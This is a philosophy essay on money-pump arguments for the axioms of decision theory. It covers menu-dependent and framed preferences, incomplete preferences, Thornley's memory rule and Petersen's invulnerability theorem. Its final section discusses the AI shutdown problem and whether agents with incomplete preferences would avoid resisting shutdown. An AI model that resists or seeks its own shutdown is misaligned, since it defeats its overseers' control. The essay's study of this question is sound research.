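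Gustafsson faces the same impossible choices in defending his pumps. Suppose someone has Maurice's preferences and also prefers mountaineering to "home when the only alternative is Rome". Their preferences are cyclic even after the split, but no exploiter can offer mountaineering in exchange for a weekend whose only alternative is Rome. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may care about the cowardice and not the list of alternatives. "Home when the only alternative is Rome" is then the same outcome as "home without being a coward", and Maurice can face a real choice between that and mountaineering. For example, he may have promised to look after a sick neighbour, so that nobody could call it cowardly to stay. The pump can then go ahead. If Gustafsson is right, somebody could exploit a Maurice who fails Dreier's test.

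### Leaving the description to the agent

Herb's concern with a strange property of his shares is unusual, but not necessarily irrational. According to Mamou, the philosopher Philip Pettit held that people want outcomes for their properties, so decision theory has to look at properties to say which outcomes are the same. Someone may want to see a film tonight because it would be fun and not want to because it would disappoint his mother. Pettit thought we could use everyday psychology to work out which properties matter. This explains why Maurice's reason sounds familiar and Herb's doesn't, but everyday psychology describes what people usually care about, not what they can rationally care about. Mamou finds Pettit's appeal to it unsupported.

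Mamou proposes leaving the question of how outcomes should be described out of decision theory. The theory takes a description as given and applies only if it includes everything the agent cares about. If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" cover everything Maurice cares about, his preferences are cyclic and he is irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, there are four outcomes and he is rational. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, so transitivity does rule something out. A separate theory would have to determine which descriptions are acceptable, and Mamou leaves it for others to develop. Mamou thinks Broome's argument fails, because moderate Humeanism is only a claim about preferences over outcomes that have already been described.

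Mamou also considers whether the problem arises only because decision theorists usually treat outcomes as separate items. In Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, preferences hold between propositions, and the value of "I stay at home" is an average over the ways it could be true:

V(home) = P(coward | home) · V(home, a coward) + P(not a coward | home) · V(home, not a coward).

Suppose Maurice gives non-cowardly home a value of 3, Rome 2, mountaineering 1 and cowardly home 0. If he doesn't know which invitations are coming and thinks there is an even chance that staying home would be cowardly, home is worth 1.5, which is between Rome and mountaineering. If the only alternative is Rome, he knows that staying isn't cowardly, so home is worth 3 and he stays. If the only alternative is mountaineering, home is worth 0 and he goes. He also chooses Rome over mountaineering, so one set of values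 produces all three of his choices. But Herb could do the same with outcomes like "Fiat rather than Volkswagen", so Mamou is right that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle who is rational.

Filipović argues that any limit which leaves the description to the agent will be too permissive, because the same interests determine both what counts as an outcome and how the agent ranks it. If Fiat appears in two places in Herb's ranking, something about it must matter to him in one place and not in the other, and that difference will justify splitting it into two outcomes. This is a fair criticism of Mamou's proposal as an answer to Herb. It has more force against people who choose a description after seeing that they have a cycle. Someone who said beforehand that only rank and salary mattered has already fixed the description and can't add to it when the dean asks for payment.

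### Keeping the outcomes plain

Filipović thinks that the search for a good limit on redescribing outcomes is hopeless. If agents decide which differences count, nearly any preferences are consistent. If somebody else decides, rationality requires more than consistency, and what counts will vary from place to place, as ideas about cowardice do. He suggests that we stop distinguishing outcomes by the alternatives to them. An outcome is then something that a person can choose, exchange and end up with whatever else was on offer. Its history may still matter, since a stolen $100 is different from a gift of $100 whatever one turned down to get it, but staying home is the same outcome whatever the alternative was. Maurice therefore does violate transitivity, and since he is also rational, transitivity can't be a requirement in every situation.

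Filipović points instead to approaches that judge a rule for choosing by how well it performs in a given environment, such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's. One candidate rule is to take the first acceptable option and stop looking. If Maurice finds home, Rome and mountaineering all acceptable, he never cycles among them, and Filipović concludes that nobody can money-pump him.

Maurice keeps his money only if the weekend he already has counts as the first option. Otherwise, the first option is the exploiter's first offer, which in the Upfront Money Pump is home minus a small fee. If Maurice finds home acceptable, he probably also finds it acceptable with a dollar less, and the rule tells him to take it. Filipović calls his proposal a brief draft and leaves it to others to work out which rules suit which situations, so it is hard to say yet whether Herb would break any of them.

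### What the limits leave for the pump to do

Broome and Gustafsson both have to say that some preferences are irrational in themselves, including a bare preference for one Fiat share over another because of what else was on offer. This might seem to make the money pump unnecessary, since Herb would already count as irrational without it.

However, the limit only makes Herb treat his two Fiats alike. His preferences are then cyclic again, and what is wrong with cyclic preferences still has to be explained. Broome doesn't need a money pump to explain it, because he takes the transitivity of "better than" to be a truth of logic, but Gustafsson does. With only one kind of Fiat, Herb's cyclic preferences have led him to pay at node 1 for shares that he could have kept for free.

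The pump gives Herb no reason to accept the limit, even if an exploiter collects a fee from him every weekend. The premise about paying for what one could have kept for free applies to him only if the shares at node 1 and the shares at node 3 are the same thing, and he says they aren't. The pump was supposed to show people a fault by standards they already accept, but the argument against Herb depends on a standard he rejects.

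Filipović draws a stronger conclusion, that money pumps work only for plain, exchangeable goods and so can't justify transitivity for any finer outcomes. This goes too far, because which differences between outcomes count depends on what the agent cares about. The pump still works against the coffee drinker, who doesn't care which cups were on the tray, and against an academic who doesn't care which contracts were on the desk. It also works against a Maurice who would rather go mountaineering than stay at home even when staying isn't cowardly. The limits on redescribing outcomes matter only when people claim to care about the menu for its own sake.

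### Ahmed's rule

In *Rational choice*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed lets choices depend on the menu without splitting any outcomes. He wants a standard of rationality with which one could argue people out of their choices. His rule is that, in any decision tree, an agent must end up only with outcomes that it would have been willing to pick if it had chosen directly from all the outcomes in the tree. If T is the tree, the requirement is

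(what the agent may end up with in T) ⊆ (what it would pick from all the outcomes of T).

Suppose someone always takes more wine over less when offered just two amounts, but would pick exactly one glass from all possible amounts. At a party, the host offers them one glass and then a second. If they accept the first, they will accept the second, so they end up with either no wine or two glasses. They wanted one, and only their own choices prevented them from having it. Ahmed thinks that anyone in this position can see what is wrong, and that a person with foresight would ask the host to limit them to one.

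Ahmed's rule allows many menu-dependent choices. Suppose two children are about to die in a collapsing building, and you can save one or both of them, but your arms will be crushed either way. Many people think that you may do nothing, but that it would be wrong to save just one child when saving both would injure you no more. If you could save only one, they think you may either do so or do nothing. On this view, saving just one child is acceptable only when you can't save both, and Ahmed's rule allows that pattern.

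The rule even permits some cycles. The two agents below make the same choices from every pair of options.

| Options on offer | One agent takes | Another agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B |
| C or A | C | C |
| A, B or C | A or B | Only A |
| Ahmed's verdict | Rational | Irrational |

Suppose each agent first chooses between two menus, "A or C" and "B or C". The agent on the right will end up with C or B, although it would have picked only A from the three. The agent on the left can choose "B or C" and end up with B, which it was happy to have. In general, an agent with cyclic preferences over three options passes if it would be content with at least two of them when all three are available. Herb might pass by this standard without splitting Fiat.

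The rule still constrains choices, because it excludes the agent on the right. It also requires that if an agent would take one option over each of several others, that option is acceptable when all of them are offered together. For example, someone who would take apples over bananas, and apples over cherries, can't reject apples when all three are available.

An agent that follows the rule can also escape the Upfront Money Pump. If it would be happy with A, B or C but not with A⁻, it refuses to pay at node 1 and ends up with B or C. It does so without violating separability, since A, B and C can all still be reached from node 1. Gustafsson compares A⁻ with B alone, because refusing would lead to B, and the agent rejects this step. Ahmed thinks that the agent should ask which of the two is acceptable given everything it could still get. Gustafsson would answer that an option the agent knows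 it won't take is irrelevant. Someone with menu-dependent preferences denies this, so the disagreement is hard to settle using the pump.

Gustafsson calls a similar policy self-regulation and gives a money pump against it that uses chance. The agent has a ticket with equal chances of A, B and C. The exploiter offers to leave the agent alone for one fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the draw and then, for two fees, offers to replace A with C, B with A, or C with B, depending on what the agent has won. The agent would accept any of these swaps, so refusing the first offer would give it equal chances of A, B and C, minus two fees. It prefers to pay one fee at the start, although it could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers. Self-regulation doesn't prevent this, because the agent wouldn't have picked either of the results it can expect from among everything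 it could get.

Ahmed's rule also rules out this agent, unless it would have been content to pay a fee for a ticket it could have had for free. He only sketches how the rule extends to uncertain outcomes, but finds that it then requires something close to Independence. So the rule may allow much less menu dependence when outcomes are uncertain than it does in choices between apples and bananas.

The rule also gives the wrong answer about Maurice if we don't redescribe his outcomes. With all three weekends on offer he takes only Rome, because staying at home would be cowardly, so his choices have the same pattern as those of the agent on the right. Suppose he first chooses between "home or Rome" and "home or mountaineering". Ahmed assumes that people choose from a menu the same way however they reached it, so Maurice will end up at home or in the mountains, though he would have picked Rome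 from all three. But this gives him no reason to change his preferences. If staying at home is cowardly only when he directly refuses to go mountaineering, he can choose the first menu and stay at home with a clear conscience, which he prefers to Rome. If it is cowardly whenever he could have gone mountaineering, he would choose Rome from the first menu. To give the right answer about Maurice, the rule needs to count his two weekends at home as different outcomes, and it doesn't say when we may do that.

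## Preferences that change with the description

Maurice's preferences respond to something in the world, because an invitation to the mountains makes it cowardly for him to stay at home. In a framing effect, a preference changes when only the wording has changed, as with the patient who hears about deaths instead of survivors. In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) notes that nearly all decision theorists think wording shouldn't affect preferences. He calls this the extensionality principle and rejects it.

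Menu dependence differs from dependence on descriptions because removing an option changes what a person can have, while renaming it doesn't. *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim, 2019) models someone who becomes more cautious when a safer option is available. This could explain the Allais choices, since only one of the two menus includes a sure $1M.

A difference in history can also look like a difference in framing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked one group to imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost a $10 bill. Of this group, 88% said they would still pay $10 to see the play. In a second group, who imagined losing a $10 ticket instead, only 46% said they would buy another. In both cases people were $10 poorer and had no ticket, but they had lost different things, so the cases differed in history as well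 as wording.

### Buying at one description and selling at another

Suppose a shopper values a pack of minced beef at $12 when the label says "75% lean" and at $10 when it says "25% fat". A grocer sells her the pack for $12 under the first label, replaces it with the second, and buys the pack back for $10. She has lost $2 and has no beef, and the grocer can repeat the two trades.

If she hasn't noticed that the labels describe the same meat, this isn't a money pump in the strict sense, because the grocer knows something she doesn't. Her ignorance is a weak excuse, since she could find out by subtracting 25 from 100. If she does know, and also knows what the grocer will offer, she can avoid the loss by looking ahead. She predicts that she would sell the pack for $10, so she doesn't buy it for $12.

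### A worse pair of gambles

In their clearest example, which doesn't depend on changing any labels, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions and asked them to look at both before answering.

| Decision | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gain $240 (84% chose this) | 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
| Second | Lose $750 (13%) | 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

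The most popular combination, which 73% chose, was the sure gain with the gamble on losses. Only 3% chose the gamble on gains with the sure loss. To compare the two combinations, we can add up what each one pays:

- The popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, because the sure $240 is added to a loss of either nothing or $1,000.
- The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, because the sure loss of $750 is subtracted from a gain of either $1,000 or nothing.

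The unpopular pair is therefore $10 better at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman offered another 86 people a choice between the two totals, all of them took the better one.

A bookmaker could exploit the popular answers. Someone who has these preferences but starts with the unpopular pair would swap the gamble on gains for the sure $240, and the sure loss for the gamble on losses. If one draw settles both gambles, the bookmaker makes exactly $10 whatever happens. Like the buyer in an ordinary Dutch book, this person loses by judging each offer on its own. The effect persisted with real money. In a version with stakes a fiftieth of the size, where one participant in ten played for money, 60% chose the worse pair and 6% chose the better one.

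In this example it is obvious which answer to give up, but often it isn't. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group 78% preferred the gamble, although the two programmes were the same. People tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses, and here the wording determined which they thought about.

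Consistency requires the same answer to both versions, but it doesn't determine whether that answer should be to gamble. Tversky and Kahneman suggest it may help to ask "What will I feel then?" rather than "What do I want now?" They also point out that a description can change how an outcome feels when it happens. When it does, the outcomes differ, and caring about the difference needn't be a framing effect.

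### Agamemnon's daughter

Bermúdez defends people who value an option differently under two descriptions even though they know that both fit it. He doesn't defend the answers in these experiments. He notes that people typically retract them once someone points out the inconsistency, and that showing both descriptions together tends to remove the effect.

His main example is Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail his ships and people than murder his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. In general, if o is an outcome and F₁ and F₂ are two descriptions of it, the agent has the preferences

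F₁(o) > A > F₂(o),

while knowing that F₁(o) and F₂(o) are the same outcome. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would form a true cycle only if the agent also had to treat the two descriptions as interchangeable, which he denies.

Bermúdez argues that a rational preference needs a reason, and that someone making a complicated decision should consider all the relevant reasons. A reason that is vivid under one description of an option may be almost invisible under another, so a careful person will consider the option under several descriptions, and may prefer it under one but not another. He thinks such preferences "inherit the rationality of the process that generated them".

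The obvious objection is that anyone who knows that two descriptions fit the same outcome must value it the same under both. Whatever counts against murdering Iphigenia also counts against following Artemis's will, because they would be the same act. A description can remind Agamemnon of a reason, but can't create or remove one. Broome's requirement of indifference would give the same result, since a change of words gives nobody a reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

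Bermúdez replies that we always prefer outcomes under a description, because nobody can choose between outcomes without describing them in some way. That may be true of how people think, but Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind and must still either sacrifice his daughter or not. Bermúdez's premise that a careful person should consider all the reasons also seems to count against his view, because it implies that Agamemnon should weigh the goddess's command and his daughter's life together. Two separate verdicts that each leave something out are at best a step toward that overall judgment.

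In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) object that Bermúdez conflates preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On this reading, Agamemnon finds one aspect of the sacrifice better than failing his people and another aspect worse, and may not yet have a preference about the sacrifice itself. His preferences would then be incomplete, like those of the torn man in Sartre's example.

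Bermúdez gives a more everyday example, about self-control. Someone at a party prefers another drink to a clear head in the morning, but prefers "having successfully resisted the drink" to the drink. If they think of leaving as having successfully resisted the drink, they can leave without acting against their preferences, which Bermúdez considers an advantage over resolute choice. He cites an experiment in which children could have a treat immediately or wait for a larger one. Children told to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as "little, brown logs" waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those told to think about how the treats tasted.

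Choosing how to describe an option can help people do what they planned. But Bermúdez says that having resisted may be valuable because it is virtuous, or because it suggests that the person will resist again. These are facts about going home sober that the description "a clear head in the morning" leaves out. Once the person at the party considers them, a single preference for leaving is enough to explain the choice. The example supports looking at an option under several descriptions before deciding, but it doesn't support still ranking the option differently under different descriptions afterwards.

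### A pump for someone who knows both descriptions

After seeing both labels together, the shopper might settle on a single price, such as $11. The grocer could then no longer profit from changing the label, but there would also be no framing effect left to defend. She might instead be unable to settle on any price, in which case her preferences are incomplete. Or her price might still depend on which label the grocer shows her, even though she knows the meat is the same.

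In this last case, the grocer can exploit her even if she looks ahead. Suppose she already owns the pack, and he tells her everything he is about to do:

1. With the "75% lean" label showing, he asks for 50 cents to leave her alone. If she pays, the series ends.
2. If she refuses, he will cover that label with "25% fat" and offer her $11 for the pack.

She knows she would accept the second offer, because by then the pack would be worth only $10 to her. So at the first step, refusing leads to $11, while paying leaves her with a pack she values at $12, less the 50 cents she paid. She pays, although she could have kept the pack for free by refusing both offers. Knowing that the labels are equivalent doesn't help her, because her choices don't depend on that knowledge.

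Bermúdez's agents are meant to hold both descriptions in mind at once, so a grocer couldn't control them by changing a label, and this pump wouldn't work on them. But they must still accept or refuse when offered $11 for the pack, and if they make the same choice whichever label is showing, their choices satisfy the extensionality principle.

### Surviving without consistent preferences

The shopper could also keep her two prices and protect herself by refusing any trade that would leave her with goods she has had before and less money than she had then. Under this rule, she won't pay the 50 cents, since she would have the same pack and less money. When the "25% fat" label goes on, she sells the pack for $11, but she won't buy it back for $11.90 when the grocer restores the first label. She can still profit from a careless grocer by buying at $10 and selling at $12.

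In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement of "maximal opportunism", roughly that the agent also takes the gains open to it. Without some such requirement, an agent could be safe by never trading. Cubitt and Sugden show that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

An agent can therefore survive every series of trades without having a single ranking of options, or even giving a consistent answer to the same question. Cubitt and Sugden also give two conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, imply that choices follow a single ranking and obey the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of Independence. Anyone who wants to derive these principles from money pumps has to defend such further conditions, because the threat of losing money isn't enough to establish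 the principles.

But the shopper's rule violates separability, since her only reason for refusing to pay $11.90 for beef she values at $12 is that she used to own it. Whether she ends up with the beef or the money also depends on which label the grocer used first. The rule protects her from a sure loss, but it is hard to say that she gets what she wants.

### When traders compete

Competition may protect people who have no such rule. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life, and so values one at $10 million. The mistake costs them nothing if many sellers compete, because they pay the same price as everyone else. But if they believe that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them almost $10 million.

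Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a version of this for people whose preferences change over time. These people can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour and any time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for consumption in each period. In a competitive market equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply reduces what they started with.

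In Laibson's example, a consumer has 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. On day 1 their utility is

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts consumed on each day. They want days 2 and 3 to be equal, and wrongly expect to want the same tomorrow. But on day 2 their utility is ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so they now want twice as much on day 2 as on day 3.

| | One trader | Competing traders |
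|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader leaves the consumer with less on every day. Competing traders offer better prices, so a consumer who changes their mind in the same way ends up with what they had at the start. A consumer who correctly predicted the change of mind would be safe even from the single trader.

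This protection has limits. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, people who mispredict their own behaviour may again lose out. The theorem also concerns preferences that change over time, not preferences that change with a seller's wording. Competition should still help the shopper, since she can't lose $2 a round if rival grocers buy and sell mince at $11 under either label. But sellers can also compete by presenting prices more flatteringly. In a study Laibson cites, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 eBay auctions with randomly assigned shipping charges. Revenue was $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14, including shipping, when they charged $3.99 for it. Competition didn't protect bidders from paying more, though they may simply have overlooked the charge.

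Showing that people with unusual preferences are safe in a market answers only some charges of irrationality. Laibson explains that economists use money pumps to argue that such people would go bankrupt and so would matter little to the economy, or that such preferences must be rare because we seldom see people trading themselves into poverty. Laibson and Yariv's theorem undermines both arguments, since people with unusual preferences needn't lose anything in a competitive market.

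Competition among traders doesn't answer Gustafsson, who never predicted that anyone would lose money. A shopper who would pay two different prices for the same mince, depending on how it is described, has the same preferences whether there is one trader or a hundred. If those preferences are irrational in the first case, they are irrational in the second.

A consumer can avoid a Dutch book and still do badly. Suppose the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units instead. Laibson shows that competitive trading again leads to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, and nobody has exploited the consumer. But by their preferences on each of the three days, they would have been better off not trading at all. This happens even if they foresee every change of mind. To prevent it, they would have to sign a binding contract on day 1, and there would have to be no third party willing to help them get out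 of it on day 2.

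## Incomplete preferences with a memory of refused options

The shopper with two prices for beef protected herself with a rule that sometimes overrode her preferences. An agent that can't rank some of its options can follow a similar rule without overriding any preference. When neither of two options is better, it can choose between them based on which options it has refused before. Its choices then depend on its history, though its preferences stay fixed.

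Such an agent violates the axiom of Completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think rationality governs only the judgements people actually make, so they deny that it requires Completeness. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill in the missing judgements without breaking any other rule.

### The pump for Completeness

Suppose Nora has inherited her grandfather's watch, and her cousin has his letters. She doesn't prefer either to the other. If she were indifferent between them, an extra dollar on one side would decide the matter, but it doesn't. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) works out when tests like the extra dollar reveal incomplete preferences, and finds that they needn't show any obstacle to choosing rationally. Gustafsson includes the insensitivity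 to small changes in his account of a gap. He points out that without it, replacing all of an agent's indifference with gaps would make no practical difference.

The cousin offers Nora the letters for the watch, and then offers to return the watch for the letters and a dollar. If A is the watch, B the letters and A⁻ the watch with a dollar less, Nora prefers A to A⁻ but has no preference between A and B, or between B and A⁻. Her preferences allow each trade. If she makes both, she has paid a dollar for a watch she already owned, even though she knew about both offers from the start.

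This is the basic money pump for Completeness. It is weaker than the Upfront Money Pump because it permits the loss without forcing it. Nora may just as well stop after the first trade, in which case the cousin has swapped the letters for the watch and earned nothing.

### The memory rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends a rule that prevents the loss: never choose an option if you earlier turned down one you prefer to it. When Nora swaps the watch for the letters, she turns down A. She prefers A to A⁻, so under the rule she refuses the second trade. She ends up with the letters, or with the watch if she refused the first trade, and pays nothing either way.

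The rule never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the decision tree, and she can reason backward. Suppose she reaches a node where she can have X or Y, and the rule excludes X because she earlier refused R, which she prefers to X. Following the rule would go against her preferences only if she preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer R to Y, so both options at the node would be worse than R. She would have foreseen this and taken R.

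An agent with cyclic preferences can't use this defence. At node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump, the agent has refused B, which it prefers to C. Under the rule, it must therefore keep A, although it prefers C to A.

### Why keep to the rule?

Gustafsson agrees that the cousin's scheme is a poor way to make money, but he still thinks that somebody who pays for her own watch has made a mistake in one of her choices. By the second trade, Nora can no longer get the watch for free, and she doesn't prefer keeping the letters to paying for the watch. Separability therefore implies that the second trade isn't irrational, so Gustafsson infers that the first one is. He adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later, and concludes that Nora was wrong to swap the watch for the letters even if she then keeps the letters.

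On this view, Nora should avoid any step that might lead to something worse than she could have now, unless it might also lead to something better. But Gustafsson has another money pump that exploits this caution. The cousin makes up to four offers, stopping if Nora accepts one. Assume that a difference of a dollar or two never gives Nora a preference between options she otherwise can't rank.

| Offer | Nora is cautious but ignores past refusals | Nora follows the memory rule |
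|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the watch for $1 | Pays, because refusing might end with her paying $2 | Refuses, because she can keep the watch for free |
| 2. Keep the watch for $2 | May pay or refuse | Refuses, because she has turned down the same thing for $1 |
| 3. Swap the watch for the letters | Swaps, because refusing might end with the letters and $1 less | May swap or refuse |
| 4. Swap the watch and $1 for the letters | May swap or refuse | Refuses, because she has turned down the letters for free |

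The table is again easiest to read from the bottom. Without the memory rule, Nora pays a dollar at the first offer, although she could have kept the watch for free by refusing all four offers. This time her preferences and caution force the loss. With the rule, she ends up with the watch or the letters and pays nothing.

The rule helps Nora at the first offer only if she can count on following it later, and Gustafsson asks why it would be irrational to drop it when she has no preference against doing so. A defender may answer, as with resolute plans, that keeping to the rule is merely permissible. But if dropping it isn't irrational either, Gustafsson can still use his argument about the two trades to say that the first trade was irrational.

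But suppose Nora has followed the rule for years. She swaps the watch, fully expecting to keep the letters, and then buys the watch back on a whim. It seems odd to say that her mistake was the swap. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain how she will choose later, and replies that his argument assumes nothing about her beliefs. He concedes that the argument would fail if breaking the rule were irrational, but separability excludes that. A defender can also reject his premise that a foreseeable sequence of this kind always contains some irrationality. Nora had good grounds for expecting to keep the letters, and she lost a dollar because her prediction was wrong.

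### Petersen's theorem

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) formalized the memory rule and proved what it achieves. He distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if its preferences never even permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Without the rule, Nora isn't opportunistic, because her preferences allow her to buy back her own watch.

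Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another. It then eliminates any option it likes exactly as much as one already eliminated, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. For example, if Nora were indifferent between A⁻ and a photograph, she couldn't choose the photograph when A was available, even if she had a gap between the photograph and A.

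Petersen's version for decision trees, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets an agent follow a plan at a given node if the plan meets two conditions:

- It survives Bradley's eliminations among the plans still available.
- No acceptable plan that was available earlier was better.

The second condition depends on the agent's memory of refused options. It only narrows down the plans that the agent's present preferences already allow, so it never requires the agent to take the worse of two options.

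The results require what Bradley calls Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, but not transitivity. This condition forbids any cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as well as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fails it, so the theorem doesn't show that the academic with three contracts is safe from exploitation.

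For agents that meet the condition, Petersen proves the following:

- If there are no chance events, even a myopic agent that uses Bradley's rule is unexploitable. It needs no memory.
- If there are no chance events, a naive agent that uses the dynamic rule can reach every ending that was acceptable at the start, and no others. It is therefore opportunistic.
- With chance events, a plan is acceptable to this naive agent at the start exactly when the rest of it is acceptable later. This holds if the agent's preferences are stable and its later plans don't affect the probabilities.
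- For a sophisticated agent that uses the dynamic rule, the same result holds even when its plans do affect the probabilities. Bradley's rule without the memory isn't enough to make a sophisticated agent opportunistic.

The first result is compatible with Gustafsson's four-offer pump, which forces a loss on an agent that looks ahead, is cautious about ties, and ignores its past refusals. A myopic agent avoids that loss because it refuses to pay a dollar for a watch it already has.

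Some of this is built into Petersen's rule, since its second condition carries an earlier comparison forward, much as Machina's rule does. But any preferences would pass Machina's test, whereas Petersen's theorem excludes cyclic ones. Petersen's later paper *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, in *Theory and Decision*, characterises the most permissive rule of this type for preferences that are incomplete but transitive.

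### Why the question arises for artificial agents

Thornley and Petersen wrote about whether advanced artificial agents must come to maximise expected utility. People often argue that such agents won't let anyone exploit them and will therefore obey the axioms. Adam Bales examined this argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) and concluded that it fails.

Completeness matters because of the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that neither resists nor tries to cause its own shutdown. An agent with complete preferences would be neutral only if it valued continuing and being shut down exactly equally, and the slightest improvement to either would make it prefer that one. An agent with a preferential gap between the two still has no preference after a small improvement to either, so Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences.

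Gustafsson's objection has less force here because this debate is about how a capable system will behave. A system that reliably follows the memory rule keeps its money whether or not abandoning the rule would be irrational. However, a reason for the system to get rid of the gaps in its preferences could undermine Thornley's proposal.

### Would the agent gain by completing its preferences?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that there is such a reason. They picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that acts only when no member objects. Each member has a complete ranking, but the committee can miss gains that its members would secure by making a deal in advance.

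Suppose Nora's inheritance depends on a coin toss. On heads she gets the watch, and her cousin offers her the letters and $1 for it. On tails she gets the letters, and he offers her the watch and $1 for them. She can accept or refuse each offer, so she has four possible plans.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Complete ranking that leads to this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swap | Letters and $1 | Watch and $1 | Indifferent between watch and letters |
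| Always end with the letters | Letters and $1 | Letters | Letters better by more than $1 |
| Always end with the watch | Watch | Watch and $1 | Watch better by more than $1 |
| Never swap | Watch | Letters | None |

On Nora's committee, one member favours the watch and vetoes the swap on heads, while another favours the letters and vetoes the swap on tails, so they never swap. But always swapping gives the same even chance of the watch or the letters, plus a dollar. Both members would gain by agreeing beforehand to swap every time. If they kept making such deals, the committee would come to act like a single agent with complete preferences. Wentworth thinks that an agent with no internal committee would commit itself to the same course for the same reason.

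Nora may not lose anything by never swapping. If the coin lands heads, she has the watch when she could have had the letters and $1, and she doesn't prefer one to the other. The same is true on tails. She does worse only if we compare her chances and ignore which outcome goes with which side of the coin. Francis and Gustafsson discuss conflicts with this structure in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), and argue that the better chances should decide. If they are right, Nora should rule out never swapping. Thornley's simple rule doesn't exclude it, because she has refused nothing when the coin lands.

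Petersen's rule does exclude "never swap", because the agent compares whole plans at the start and every ranking that fits Nora's preferences puts "always swap" above "never swap". She can pick any of the other plans, as long as she remembers which one she picked. Petersen therefore replied to Wentworth that no other course of action would predictably leave the agent better off by its own standards, so it has nothing to gain from a commitment.

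Another participant in the exchange objected that the agent can't gain because it already behaves as the committee would after making its deals. The table shows that this is partly true. Each plan Nora may follow is one that some agent with complete preferences would choose, so nobody could tell from a single plan that her preferences have gaps. But each complete ranking in the table leads to only one plan, while Nora's preferences permit three.

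### Does the memory rule close the gaps over time?

Each refusal excludes some later choices, so an agent that has refused enough options might end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. Suppose Nora has the watch again and her cousin makes five offers, but this time the offers continue after she accepts one.

| Offer | What the memory rule allows | What Nora does |
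|---|---|---|
| 1. Letters for the watch | Either | Swaps |
| 2. Watch for the letters | Either | Swaps back |
| 3. Letters and $1 for the watch | Either | Keeps the watch |
| 4. Letters for the watch | Only keeping the watch | Keeps the watch |
| 5. Letters and $2 for the watch | Either | Swaps or keeps the watch |

The first two swaps show that Nora prefers neither item to the other. Her third choice shows that she isn't indifferent, because if she were, the extra dollar would have persuaded her. Someone who assumed she cared only about the watch, the letters and money could therefore detect the gap in her preferences while she was following the rule.

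But the gap has narrowed. She accepted the letters at the first offer and must refuse them at the fourth, because she has since turned down the letters plus a dollar. Suppose it would take $500 on top of the letters to make her prefer them. If the cousin raises his offer a dollar at a time and she keeps refusing, each refusal stops her from accepting any lower offer later. After she refuses the letters plus $499, she acts almost as if she had put an exact price on the watch. That price would have been different if she had refused different offers. Her choices match a complete ranking only once she has refused, for every pair of options with a gap, something better than one of the two, which may take a very long time or never happen.

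Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows its decision tree, because the plans that were acceptable at the start remain equally acceptable, and the agent is just carrying out one of them. If a mule that can't rank hay against water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. In a 2026 discussion of Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Anthony DiGiovanni drew a similar distinction between representing someone's behaviour with complete preferences and asking whether they should have complete preferences when they decide.

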